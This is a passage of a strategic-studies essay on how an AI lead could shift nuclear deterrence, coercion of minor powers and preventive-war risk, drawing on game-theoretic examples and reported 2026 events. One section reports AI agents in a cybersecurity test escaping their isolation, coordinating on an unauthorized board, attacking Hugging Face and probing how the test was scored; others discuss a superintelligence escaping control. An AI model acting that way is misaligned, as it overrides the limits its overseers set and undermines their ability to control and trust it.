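Deterrence might therefore fail for some countries and not for others. A leader with the abilities in the second row would have a fairly good chance against North Korea but a poor one against Russia. An AI lead could remove the weakest states from Monteiro's list of major powers long before it produced a hegemon. Even a successful attack on China would not make the United States a hegemon, because Russia would still have its nuclear weapons and strong reason to put them on alert.

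In reality, the warheads' chances of survival would not be independent, because a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, which survive or sink together. Suppose the 600 warheads are split evenly among six submarines, each with a 1 percent chance of escaping. The expected number of surviving warheads is still 6, but the chance that no submarine escapes is 0.99⁶, or 94 percent. Complete success is more likely than in the first example, but failure is much worse, because if one submarine escapes with its 100 warheads, about ten of them will get past defences that intercept 90 percent.

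The leader's own systems can fail together too. If the software mistakes warheads for decoys, it might do so for every interceptor at once. Suppose the leader's model gives the 99.4 percent chance of success in the bottom row, but its advisers think there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would ruin the attack. The chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.994, or about 89 percent. Building more interceptors of the same kind could not raise it above 90 percent. Only evidence that the flaw does not exist could, and the leader cannot get that evidence from a full test.

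This doubt matters a great deal because failure would be so costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the gain must be before a first strike pays. If the strike succeeds with probability *p* and failure costs *D*, then, leaving out fixed costs, the gain from success must exceed

(1 − *p*) × *D* ÷ *p*.

If the chance of success is 99.4 percent, the gain has to be worth only 0.6 percent of the loss from failure. A 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw lowers the chance of success to about 89 percent, and the gain then has to be worth about 12 percent of that loss, roughly twenty times as much. The paper argues that a race for artificial general intelligence is different, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field and the loser could not retaliate. Fearon disputes this assumption.

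*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) summarizes a then unpublished manuscript by the researcher Coates on the conditions a decisive strategic advantage would require. According to Coates, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation until it was no longer disastrous, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. Coates concludes that such an advantage is unlikely even for a country that alone possesses powerful AI. The harm a single warhead can do supports this conclusion. One could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city, so an expected 0.6 warheads in retaliation would still be a disaster.

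### Whether countermeasures would come in time

Most of these replies assume that the weaker side has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether the leader turns progress in AI into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, those states' forces could at times be unusually vulnerable.

The leader would also need years to fill an ocean with sensors or build a national missile defence, and rivals would see it happening. But they might not notice if the leader got better at analysing data it already collects. This seems the most plausible way for a second-strike force to become vulnerable without its owner knowing. The leader would still have to turn the analysis into a working plan and persuade a president to trust it. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

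The danger also depends on which country leads. China and Russia rely heavily on mobile launchers, and Winter-Levy says AI has already proven useful for finding such targets in large sets of images. The United States has no land-based mobile launchers and relies more on submarines, which can sail directly into the open Atlantic and Pacific. An American lead would therefore probably threaten China's forces sooner than an equal Chinese lead would threaten America's. China could still keep its submarines close to home and protect them with its own sensors, and many ways to hide launchers require no advanced AI.

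### Between deterrence and disarmament

An AI lead might weaken a rival's nuclear force without destroying its ability to retaliate. Many academic theorists think this would change little, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could devastate the United States. The United States has nevertheless long pursued a policy of "damage limitation". Supporters of the policy think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a president who expected to lose only two could make more believable threats.

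Fearon's account of nuclear bargaining helps explain the disagreement. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. He thinks this is why the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, despite having a larger economy and thousands more warheads. Damage limitation would let the AI leader accept a higher risk of nuclear war, but a government fighting for its survival might still accept more.

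This could blur the line between major and minor powers in Monteiro's theory. A China that could destroy two American cities would still be very dangerous to invade, but it might have to give way over Taiwan or a trade dispute where a China with a secure arsenal would not. The world would still be unipolar, but the unipole could get its way with major powers more often than it can today.

### Fear of a first strike

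Rivals could fear that the leading state can disarm them even if it can't. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a perceived imbalance in technology can intensify security dilemmas, in which steps one state takes to protect itself frighten another. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

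Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely even if AI improves the leading country's chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Suppose China wrongly believes that an American attack would destroy nearly all of its weapons. China would then have a reason to launch early, and if the United States knew this, it would have a reason to attack first. War could start even if neither government wanted it or had any real prospect of disarming the other.

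Some measures that protect nuclear forces make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions moving launchers faster, communicating with them less and giving junior commanders authority to fire. A state might also automate its response, although several nuclear powers have said that people should make these decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, these powers have no agreed definition of human control and have not held sustained talks on how to put it into practice.

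Adding warheads is a simpler response. With the abilities in the table's second row, the leader's chance of escaping retaliation falls from 55 percent against 600 warheads to 21 percent against 1,550. New START expired in February 2026, and the United States, Russia and China are upgrading their arsenals. A larger arsenal would make a disarming strike less tempting and so help keep an AI leader from becoming a hegemon, but it would also make any nuclear war more destructive.

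## How AI would change wars between the unipole and minor powers

As long as nuclear deterrence holds, a state with a large AI lead can safely attack only countries that have no nuclear weapons. In the two-period example of preventive war, the unipole's decision to attack depended on its chance of winning now (*p*), the cost of the war (*c*) and what it could expect later if its opponent armed (*q*). With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.2, it attacked when *c* was below 0.625. AI could change all three values, and could also make the unipole's threats so effective that it rarely has to fight.

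### AI in the American wars of 2026

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir for the Pentagon, puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on a single map. It marks possible targets, proposes a unit to strike each one, and lets the user order the strike from the same screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, ten times as many as they could have hit before they had it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The system's language model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon reportedly also used in the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

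RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain among the countries whose armed forces already use AI to choose targets, and suggests that the novelty in Iran was the scale and pace of the strikes. The clearest measure of how much labour AI saves comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

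AI sped up the choice of targets but did not win the war, and the United States had no reliable way to turn destroyed targets into Iranian concessions. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found that after nearly nine months Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

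### When war looks cheap

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons would make it politically easier to invade a much weaker country, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die. With fewer people on the battlefield, the attacker could also more easily hide war crimes and failures from its own public.

Suppose the unipole's losses from a war, *c*, would total 0.7, with 0.3 from casualties, 0.1 from money and equipment, and 0.3 from retaliation and economic damage. At that level, it stays at peace. If automation prevents two-thirds of the casualties, *c* falls to 0.5 and the unipole attacks, even though the minor power has not changed its behavior.

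The historical evidence for this effect is hard to interpret. The United States has spent decades reducing the casualties and political risk of its wars, through a volunteer army, private contractors, precision weapons and drones, and it intervened abroad more often after 1990. But its targets lost their Soviet sponsor at about the same time, which would also have made intervention more attractive.

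The Iran war suggests that automation lowers the cost leaders expect from a war more than it lowers the actual cost. Much of the actual cost came from Iran's response, especially in the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November 2026 elections, so voters can turn against a war for reasons other than American deaths. If AI lowers the expected cost to 0.5 while the actual cost stays at 0.7, the unipole will start wars it would be better off avoiding. The memory of Iraq, which Wohlforth had hoped would restrain American leaders, did not prevent the Iran war.

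### Finding secret programmes sooner

Intelligence agencies have long collected more pictures than their analysts could look at. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. AI can do a first pass through every image, which should make it harder to hide a weapons programme.

If the unipole were more likely to discover a programme, some governments would decide not to start one. Suppose a minor power would gain 0.75 from a successful programme and lose 0.5 if the unipole discovered it and attacked. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the programme's expected value is 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.375. With a 90 percent chance, it is −0.375. The expected value is positive only if the chance of discovery is below 60 percent.

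The effect of surveillance on the unipole's decision depends on how likely it already thought its opponent was to be arming. In the earlier example with *c* = 0.3, the unipole attacked if it put that chance above 52 percent. The table assumes that surveillance is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the opponent is arming.

| Initial belief that the state is arming | Chance of an attack, without and with surveillance | Chance of attacking a state that is not arming, without and with surveillance |
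|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0%, then 42% | 0%, then 6% |
| 60% | 100%, then 58% | 40%, then 4% |

With better surveillance, a unipole already inclined to attack fights fewer wars, and far fewer mistaken ones. Such surveillance might have prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq, if the Bush administration had believed the results. But a unipole that would otherwise have left another state alone sometimes finds a reason to attack it. Discovering a weapons programme early can also make a strike easier, since there are fewer sites to destroy, although it leaves more time to negotiate.

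Recent experience does not show that AI is right about secret programmes 90 percent of the time. After months of AI-assisted bombing, UN inspectors still could not locate Iran's newest declared enrichment plant, though American intelligence may know more. Finding a radar or missile launcher from above is much easier than working out what is happening inside a tunnel.

Fast analysis can also go wrong because its information is out of date. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on part of a former military base, and American intelligence maps did not show the change. According to Klare, officials first blamed human error. Later reports that O'Connor cites also mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. A unipole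 that makes a similar mistake about a laboratory or a reactor could start a war over it.

### Why strong states' threats fail

A successful threat would spare the unipole a war, but strong states' threats fail surprisingly often. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) puts their success rate at only a third. In 2003, Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent American attempts at coercion and found that none fully succeeded.

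Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argued that weak states resist partly to protect their reputations and so deter further demands, which Monteiro also thinks they fear. A strong state could compensate by demanding less or offering something in return, but its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much the target needs. He used the example of Finland, which refused Soviet demands for territory and bases in 1939. Finland lost the war that followed and gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but the Soviet Union lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers.

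A later chapter by Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, shows how cheaper war can make threats less successful. A coercer demands part of a stake worth 1, and the target either accepts or fights. The coercer does not know whether the target is tough, so that war would cost it only *l*, or timid, so that war would cost it a larger amount, *h*. A tough target accepts any demand up to *p* + *l*, and a timid one accepts any demand up to *p* + *h*. The coercer can make the smaller demand safely or gamble on the larger one. It gambles when it puts the chance that the target is tough below

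(*h* − *l*) ÷ (*h* + *c*).

Let *p* = 0.6, *l* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.3, and suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the target is tough. If war would cost the coercer 0.3, the formula gives 33 percent, so the coercer demands 0.7 and gets it. If AI cuts the cost to 0.1, the formula gives 50 percent, so the coercer demands 0.9 and faces a 40 percent chance of war. It expects to gain more, even though its threats fail more often.

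The prospect of another dispute makes a timid target harder to coerce, because by fighting now it can pass for a tough state and face a smaller demand next time. If the next dispute matters half as much as this one, the target will refuse any demand above 0.8, when it would otherwise have accepted 0.9.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer the simpler explanation that the target gains nothing by giving in because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does. They tested part of this argument in 2018 with 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam.

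Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but made China's promise to stop there less believable, by about 0.2 points. Overall, respondents became less willing to resist. A record of keeping agreements made them about 13 percent less willing to resist, without weakening the threat. The respondents were citizens of a superpower considering another country's islands, and a president who might lose office or be killed could answer differently. The typical respondent also thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater strength could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues note that if a threat is already very believable, more power might mainly make the promise less believable.

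If governments resist to look tough, AI could help the unipole find out who is bluffing, for example by analysing intercepted messages. In Sechser's model, a coercer that knows exactly how much war would hurt its target demands the most the target will accept, and they never fight. But if governments resist because they expect punishment either way, knowing more about them will not help. A unipole that can find and kill their leaders within hours will have even more trouble convincing them that complying will keep them safe.

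Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in her book *Cheap Threats* that inexpensive weapons also weaken threats, because a threat that costs little to carry out does not show that the state making it is determined to win. She found that American threats succeeded in 55 percent of cases during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. But Sechser points out in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that she had only 19 cases. When he reclassified three doubtful successes, the Cold War rate fell to 27 percent, almost the same as the later rate. He also cites the political scientist Amy Zegart, who argues that drones make threats more believable because a country can keep flying them for a long time at little cost.

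Sechser thinks the problem is that using force is still too great a burden for the United States. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi knew that the United States could bomb Libya but would not occupy it, because President Obama had said so. This explanation fits the cases better than Chamberlain's, and it suggests that the kind of automation matters. Gaddafi would have learned nothing new about American willingness to send troops from more air strikes. Machines that could hold a city might have made a threat to overthrow him believable from the start, but no country has such machines.

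### AI in the hands of the weak

A minor power can raise the cost of attacking it without having the best AI. It can download open-weight models, buy commercial drones and use AI to look for weaknesses in its enemy's software. These tools would do little to prevent its defeat in a long war, but they could add to *c*. If automation has lowered *c* from 0.7 to 0.5, a level at which the unipole would attack, and these tools add 0.2, *c* returns to 0.7 and the unipole stays at peace.

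There is good evidence that cheap weapons can do serious harm to a stronger power, but much less evidence that AI is responsible for this. Ukraine had almost no navy when it used missiles and sea drones to drive much of Russia's Black Sea fleet away from Crimea. Iran has kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz despite American naval superiority, but the strait is narrow and Iran controls one shore. The unipole can also use the open-weight models available to minor powers, and it has more chips to run them on.

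Acquiring the tools is also dangerous if the unipole notices in advance. In the two-period example, suppose the tools would reduce what the unipole can expect later from *q* = 0.2 to zero. The unipole then attacks whenever war costs less than 0.805, so a cost of 0.7 no longer protects the minor power. Nuclear programmes create the same problem, but a government can copy software and hand out small drones within weeks, before the unipole has time to react. A large data centre takes much longer to build and is easy to see from space. Minor powers would therefore be safer with many cheap systems than if they tried to build advanced AI of their own.

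AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger, and both may expect to do well in a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. A minor power with such access has little reason to reveal it, because the unipole would then close the gap. Secret access could hurt the unipole during a war, but it could not deter the war. In this respect AI weakens Wohlforth's argument that a large power gap prevents misjudgement, because governments must be able to see the gap to be restrained by it.

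### Whether the unipole commands its own systems

The argument so far has treated the unipole as a single decision-maker whose weapons do what it orders. But in early 2026 Anthropic, which supplied AI to the American government, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. According to CSIS, a senior Pentagon official admitted that the department had relied on one AI supplier and could not easily switch to another on its classified networks. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google soon agreed to provide their models, however, so a company could evidently inconvenience the government but not stop it from using AI in war.

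Losing control of the AI itself would be more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows that a leading developer could not keep a large group of agents within the limits it had set, although these agents were not weapons and an army might supervise its systems more closely.

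If military agents did something similar to a foreign government's network, that government would not know whether Washington had ordered it. It would also have less reason to trust American promises, because a president cannot guarantee the restraint of systems that may disobey. A unipole that recognized this problem should expect a lower *p* and a higher *c*, and so be slower to attack. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race for superintelligence would instead push governments to lower their safety standards.

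They also consider a complete loss of control. A superintelligence that escaped "might itself become the hierarch", replacing the leading state at the top. Monteiro's theory would no longer apply, because it assumes that the strongest actor is a state. This would go much further than anything that has happened so far, and the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for it. Smaller failures matter sooner, because a minor power could face an attack that nobody in the unipole's government chose to make.

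### Fewer wars or less coercion

An AI lead could reduce the number of wars without making weaker states any freer. In Sechser's model, a tough target accepts any demand up to *p* + *l*. With *p* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.1, it can keep 0.3 of the stake without fighting. If AI raises *p* to 0.95, *p* + *l* is 1.05, more than the whole stake. Even the toughest target would then give up everything, and the unipole would have no reason to fight. The finding that stronger states' threats fail more often therefore holds only until *p* + *l* reaches the whole stake, after which threats always work.

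The world has not reached that point, even for the United States and its weakest opponents. Governments still doubt that the United States will make the sacrifices needed for a complete victory, expect it to break its promises, or face demands that would leave their leaders with nothing. AI might remove the first problem but leave the other two. The unipole would then get its way more often in disputes over trade, bases or alliances, but would still have to fight governments that it wanted to remove.

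Lists of wars cannot show this change. If Finland had accepted Stalin's terms in 1939, it would have lost territory without adding a war to any dataset. The capture of Maduro probably does not count as a war either, although it changed Venezuela's alignment within a year. Data on threats have a similar gap, because they leave out governments that conceded before anyone threatened them. A critic of one such dataset complained on the blog Duck of Minerva that it made military weakness look like "a key asset in coercive diplomacy". This may be partly because the strongest states get many concessions without making a threat that researchers can record.

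Weaker states would make some of these concessions willingly. Wohlforth argued that many states gain from siding with the leader, and a government may share the leader's goals or want its protection. To distinguish willing cooperation from cooperation out of fear, researchers would need to record what weaker states gave up, what they received in return, and how often they refused the unipole without suffering for it.

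## What would push other states to resist, and what could reassure them

The United States became the sole superpower because the Soviet Union collapsed, so no other state had a chance to stop it. A country that reached a similar position through AI would have to build up to it over months or years, and its rivals would see this happening while they still had nuclear weapons and perhaps the means to damage its data centres. If they expected to be at its mercy later, they would have a reason to act early, because once the lead was secure they could only bargain over how the leader used it.

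### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using this danger to keep the peace. They argued that a government would fear a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and endanger everyone if it lost control. Governments would therefore disable threatening projects by secretly sabotaging the training of new models or, if necessary, physically attacking the infrastructure. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government knew that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, none would make one.

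Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that mutual sabotage requires both sides to be ready to strike first, based on guesses about the other's research. This reverses the logic of the Cold War, when the two sides were fairly safe because neither could get away with striking first. He and two RAND colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage was not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. AI also improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious moment to attack, and a government that waited too long might find that its rival could already defend itself.

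American firms have about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms, so a Chinese attack would have to destroy about 86 percent of the American total to bring the United States down to China's level, even if China lost none of its own. A smaller attack could still delay a project that depended on a few sites, but the United States could rebuild.

Covert sabotage is more plausible than open attack. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and did not go to war over them. Similar operations might slow a rival by months, which could matter in a close race but would not stop a determined government.

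### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger of attack is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. If Chinese and Russian leaders assumed, as the racers do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, they would see the American project as a threat to their survival.

On this assumption, rivals would refrain from attacking the project only if they did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. Katzke and Futerman think none of these conditions helps the case for racing. That case already assumes that governments are well informed, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. Rivals would expect to win only if the race was close enough for the United States to lose it.

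They accept that an all-out attack on the United States would be as dangerous for the attacker as letting it win. But they think a rival might gamble on a limited attack, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and hope to contain the war that followed. This is the least convincing step in their argument, because the attacker would have to be confident that superintelligence was close, that its strike would remove the American lead, and that Washington would not escalate after losing its most valuable industry.

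### Why preventive war is unlikely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. A RAND paper on the same question, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), names four things a government would consider: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The first three resemble the terms of the preventive-war inequality in Monteiro's argument about minor powers. The fourth matters because a leader who expects war or extortion later has less to lose by fighting now.

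According to the RAND paper, leaders would be most tempted to attack if they thought AGI would quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that the first country to get it would keep. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a government that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that the more government advisers convince officials that AI will transform the world, the more likely those officials may be to consider an attack.

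Rendall and colleagues add that many policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. They also find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

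A leader might also attack to stay ahead. Burdette and Demelash found that a state was relatively more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This may be because of how computing power is distributed, since an American attack on Chinese AI would have far fewer targets than a Chinese attack on American AI. Once it had a monopoly, the leader might also have better weapons, and it would know that the technology worked. Such an attack would extend Monteiro's account of preventive war from minor powers to a nuclear-armed one. War against a nuclear-armed power would be much rarer but far more destructive.

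The idea already appears in policy advice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research centre CNAS, recommends that American officials run an exercise to work out when and how they might try to keep China from getting AGI. Such an exercise is not a plan, but Chinese officials can read the recommendation and may see it as a threat.

### A race that neither side prefers

Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a "trust dilemma", in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other to. They think people wrongly treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A country that raced alone would still have to get past three dangers: an attack by its rivals, loss of control of the AI, and a concentration of power at home that could end its democracy.

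Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race between them is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Racing alone is worth 15 if the country gets past all three dangers and 0 otherwise. With an 80 percent chance of surviving each danger, the chance of surviving all three is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so racing alone is worth about 7.7. Because this is less than the 10 from mutual restraint, the countries face a trust dilemma, and each should hold back if it is more than about 46 percent sure that the other will. But if the chance of surviving each danger is 90 percent, racing alone is worth 10.9 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma again. Two governments that disagree only about how dangerous winning is could therefore fail to cooperate.

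In Root's formal model (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026), adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

Cooperation would also require inspection. Katzke and Futerman thought inspection would be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than in 2026, when companies were selling some of their most capable models to the public while using AI to speed up their own research. An inspector would therefore have trouble telling a forbidden project from a commercial one.

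There may still be time to negotiate, because China does not seem to be racing towards AGI as single-mindedly as the leading American companies. CNAS describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing but not the main goal of Chinese AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely, through espionage if necessary, but reports that more of China's influential figures doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

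### What other states could do about a secure lead

If nobody stopped the leader, most other states would have to live with it. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes a plan for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States might eventually produce 99 percent of world output. He thinks middle powers should help the United States against China while they are still useful to it, and demand lasting access to the best AI in return.

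Siding with the leader is the easiest option at first. Davidson suggests that allies host secure data centres, buy shares in AI companies and use American AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt those companies. Allies could profit from this even without developing leading models, because AI creates much of its value in combination with factories, skilled workers and established brands, most of which are outside the United States. The United Arab Emirates had already tried something similar. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, for which the Emirates would get advanced American chips.

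But the leader can take away access to its AI. The American order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models in 2026 showed how quickly this can happen. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rival, and the ally would still depend on the patron's goodwill.

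States that supply chips or the machines to make them have more bargaining power. Under the plan that Forethought published, they would threaten to sell to China if the United States denied them access. But these suppliers also depend on the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and Taiwan relies on American help against China. China's restrictions on rare earths were effective against the United States in 2025 partly because China could withstand retaliation.

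In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended the measure in November. That dispute was over simple chips, and one with the United States over the most advanced chips could be much worse.

Only some states could credibly threaten to join China. A Gulf monarchy could buy Chinese AI without taking on a new enemy, but Japan would be relying on the country it most fears. The option would also disappear if the American lead grew so large that Chinese AI was no longer a useful substitute.

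Davidson would rather have middle powers build robots, factories and batteries than their own leading AI models, because catching up on models would be very hard. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. Davidson also wants middle powers with nuclear weapons to keep them secure.

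International institutions could help weak states act together, but they have not yet restrained a leading AI power. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The declaration did not limit what anyone could build, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

A state's choices therefore depend heavily on what it already has. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can refuse demands that threaten its survival, and a chip supplier can bargain for as long as the leader needs its products. Most others will probably accommodate the leader, as most minor powers did after 1991. Davidson warns that their bargaining power will shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so they should make their demands early.

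### If China led

China would face more immediate resistance than the United States did. It has land borders with 14 countries, four of them nuclear-armed (Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea). Strong land powers have provoked coalitions more often than sea powers have. The states most worried about China could also turn to the United States, with its nuclear arsenal, navy and existing alliances, whereas opponents of the United States had no such strong protector after 1991.

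For the same reason, a Chinese lead in AI would not immediately make China a unipole. The United States could still fight in distant regions, while China would have to acquire bases and learn to fight far from home. The world might be bipolar for years, unless AI greatly shortened that process or China could disarm the United States. Meanwhile, weaker states could look to either side for protection, which would make them safer from attack but raise the danger of war between the two powers.

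Withholding chips would be less useful against China, because the Netherlands and Taiwan already restrict what they sell to China. If China took the lead anyway, it would probably have learned to do without their products. Russia might side with China, as it has in recent years, but it would be the neighbour with the most to lose if Chinese AI ever threatened land-based nuclear forces.

CNAS advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and to offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy. It also doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, because a government would have to find worthwhile uses for it. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and expect China to gain influence in the long run as its open models are widely used. Countries that download an open model gain some independence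 because China cannot withdraw their copies, though it could stop releasing new models.

China would also find it harder to make its promises believable. It has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but as *The Manhattan Trap* notes, its growing arsenal has made some people doubt that pledge. China has no independent legislature that could openly oppose an attack. Its leaders stay in power longer than American presidents, so its policy may change less often, but outsiders have fewer ways to tell when a change is coming.

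### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They propose restraint to serve American interests rather than as a favour to China, because it would make a preventive war less likely.

A rival may not need to trust the United States completely to stay at peace. Suppose it would lose 100 if the United States overpowered it later and 20 if it went to war now. It attacks if it puts the chance of being overpowered above 20 percent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it stays at peace only if it puts the chance that the United States would abuse that advantage below 20 percent. But suppose it sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get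 it. It will stay at peace as long as it thinks abuse is less than 80 percent likely, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Patell and Guest think this kind of doubt is realistic, and that modest reassurance could be enough. As the American lead became clearer, the same rival would need much more reassurance.

A government can reassure a rival with a costly signal, an action whose cost shows that the government means what it says or gives it a reason to keep its word. Simply spending money does not work here, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would match any payment a restrained one was willing to make. Suppose a preventive war would also cost the United States 20. A government with no wish to dominate would pay up to 20 to avoid it. One that planned to dominate would pay up to 70, because it would gain another 50 by waiting until it was strong enough.

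A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle, but in this example it would have to be at least 50, and the penalty for breaking a public promise is usually much smaller. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial for a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem."

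Intentions can also change (the "type shift problem"). If each new president had a 10 percent chance of wanting to dominate other countries, the chance of at least one such president in five would be 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Rivals can cite Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement and the overthrow of Gaddafi as precedents. Having so much power might also change a leader who had sincerely meant to show restraint. A short lead would reduce this problem, because the promise of restraint would have to last only until the rival caught up.

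A "foreclosure guarantee" would avoid both problems by making abuse impossible, even for a future leader with much to gain from breaking the promise. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the ability to design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to help attack another country even on the president's orders.

Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests, and a system useful for ordinary science might still help invent weapons that work without that system. The guarantee would also have to carry over when one AI system helps build the next. But if it did, people might be unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

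Davidson wants middle powers to make a very similar demand, for a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. He admits that to make its refusal binding, the United States would have to hand political and military power permanently to AI, which might seem insane to Americans. Checking that the refusal was binding would mean predicting whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the superintelligence, which he compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

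### Which measures another government could check

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Some could begin soon, while others depend on technology that does not exist. The last column of the table lists what a rival such as China could probably verify.

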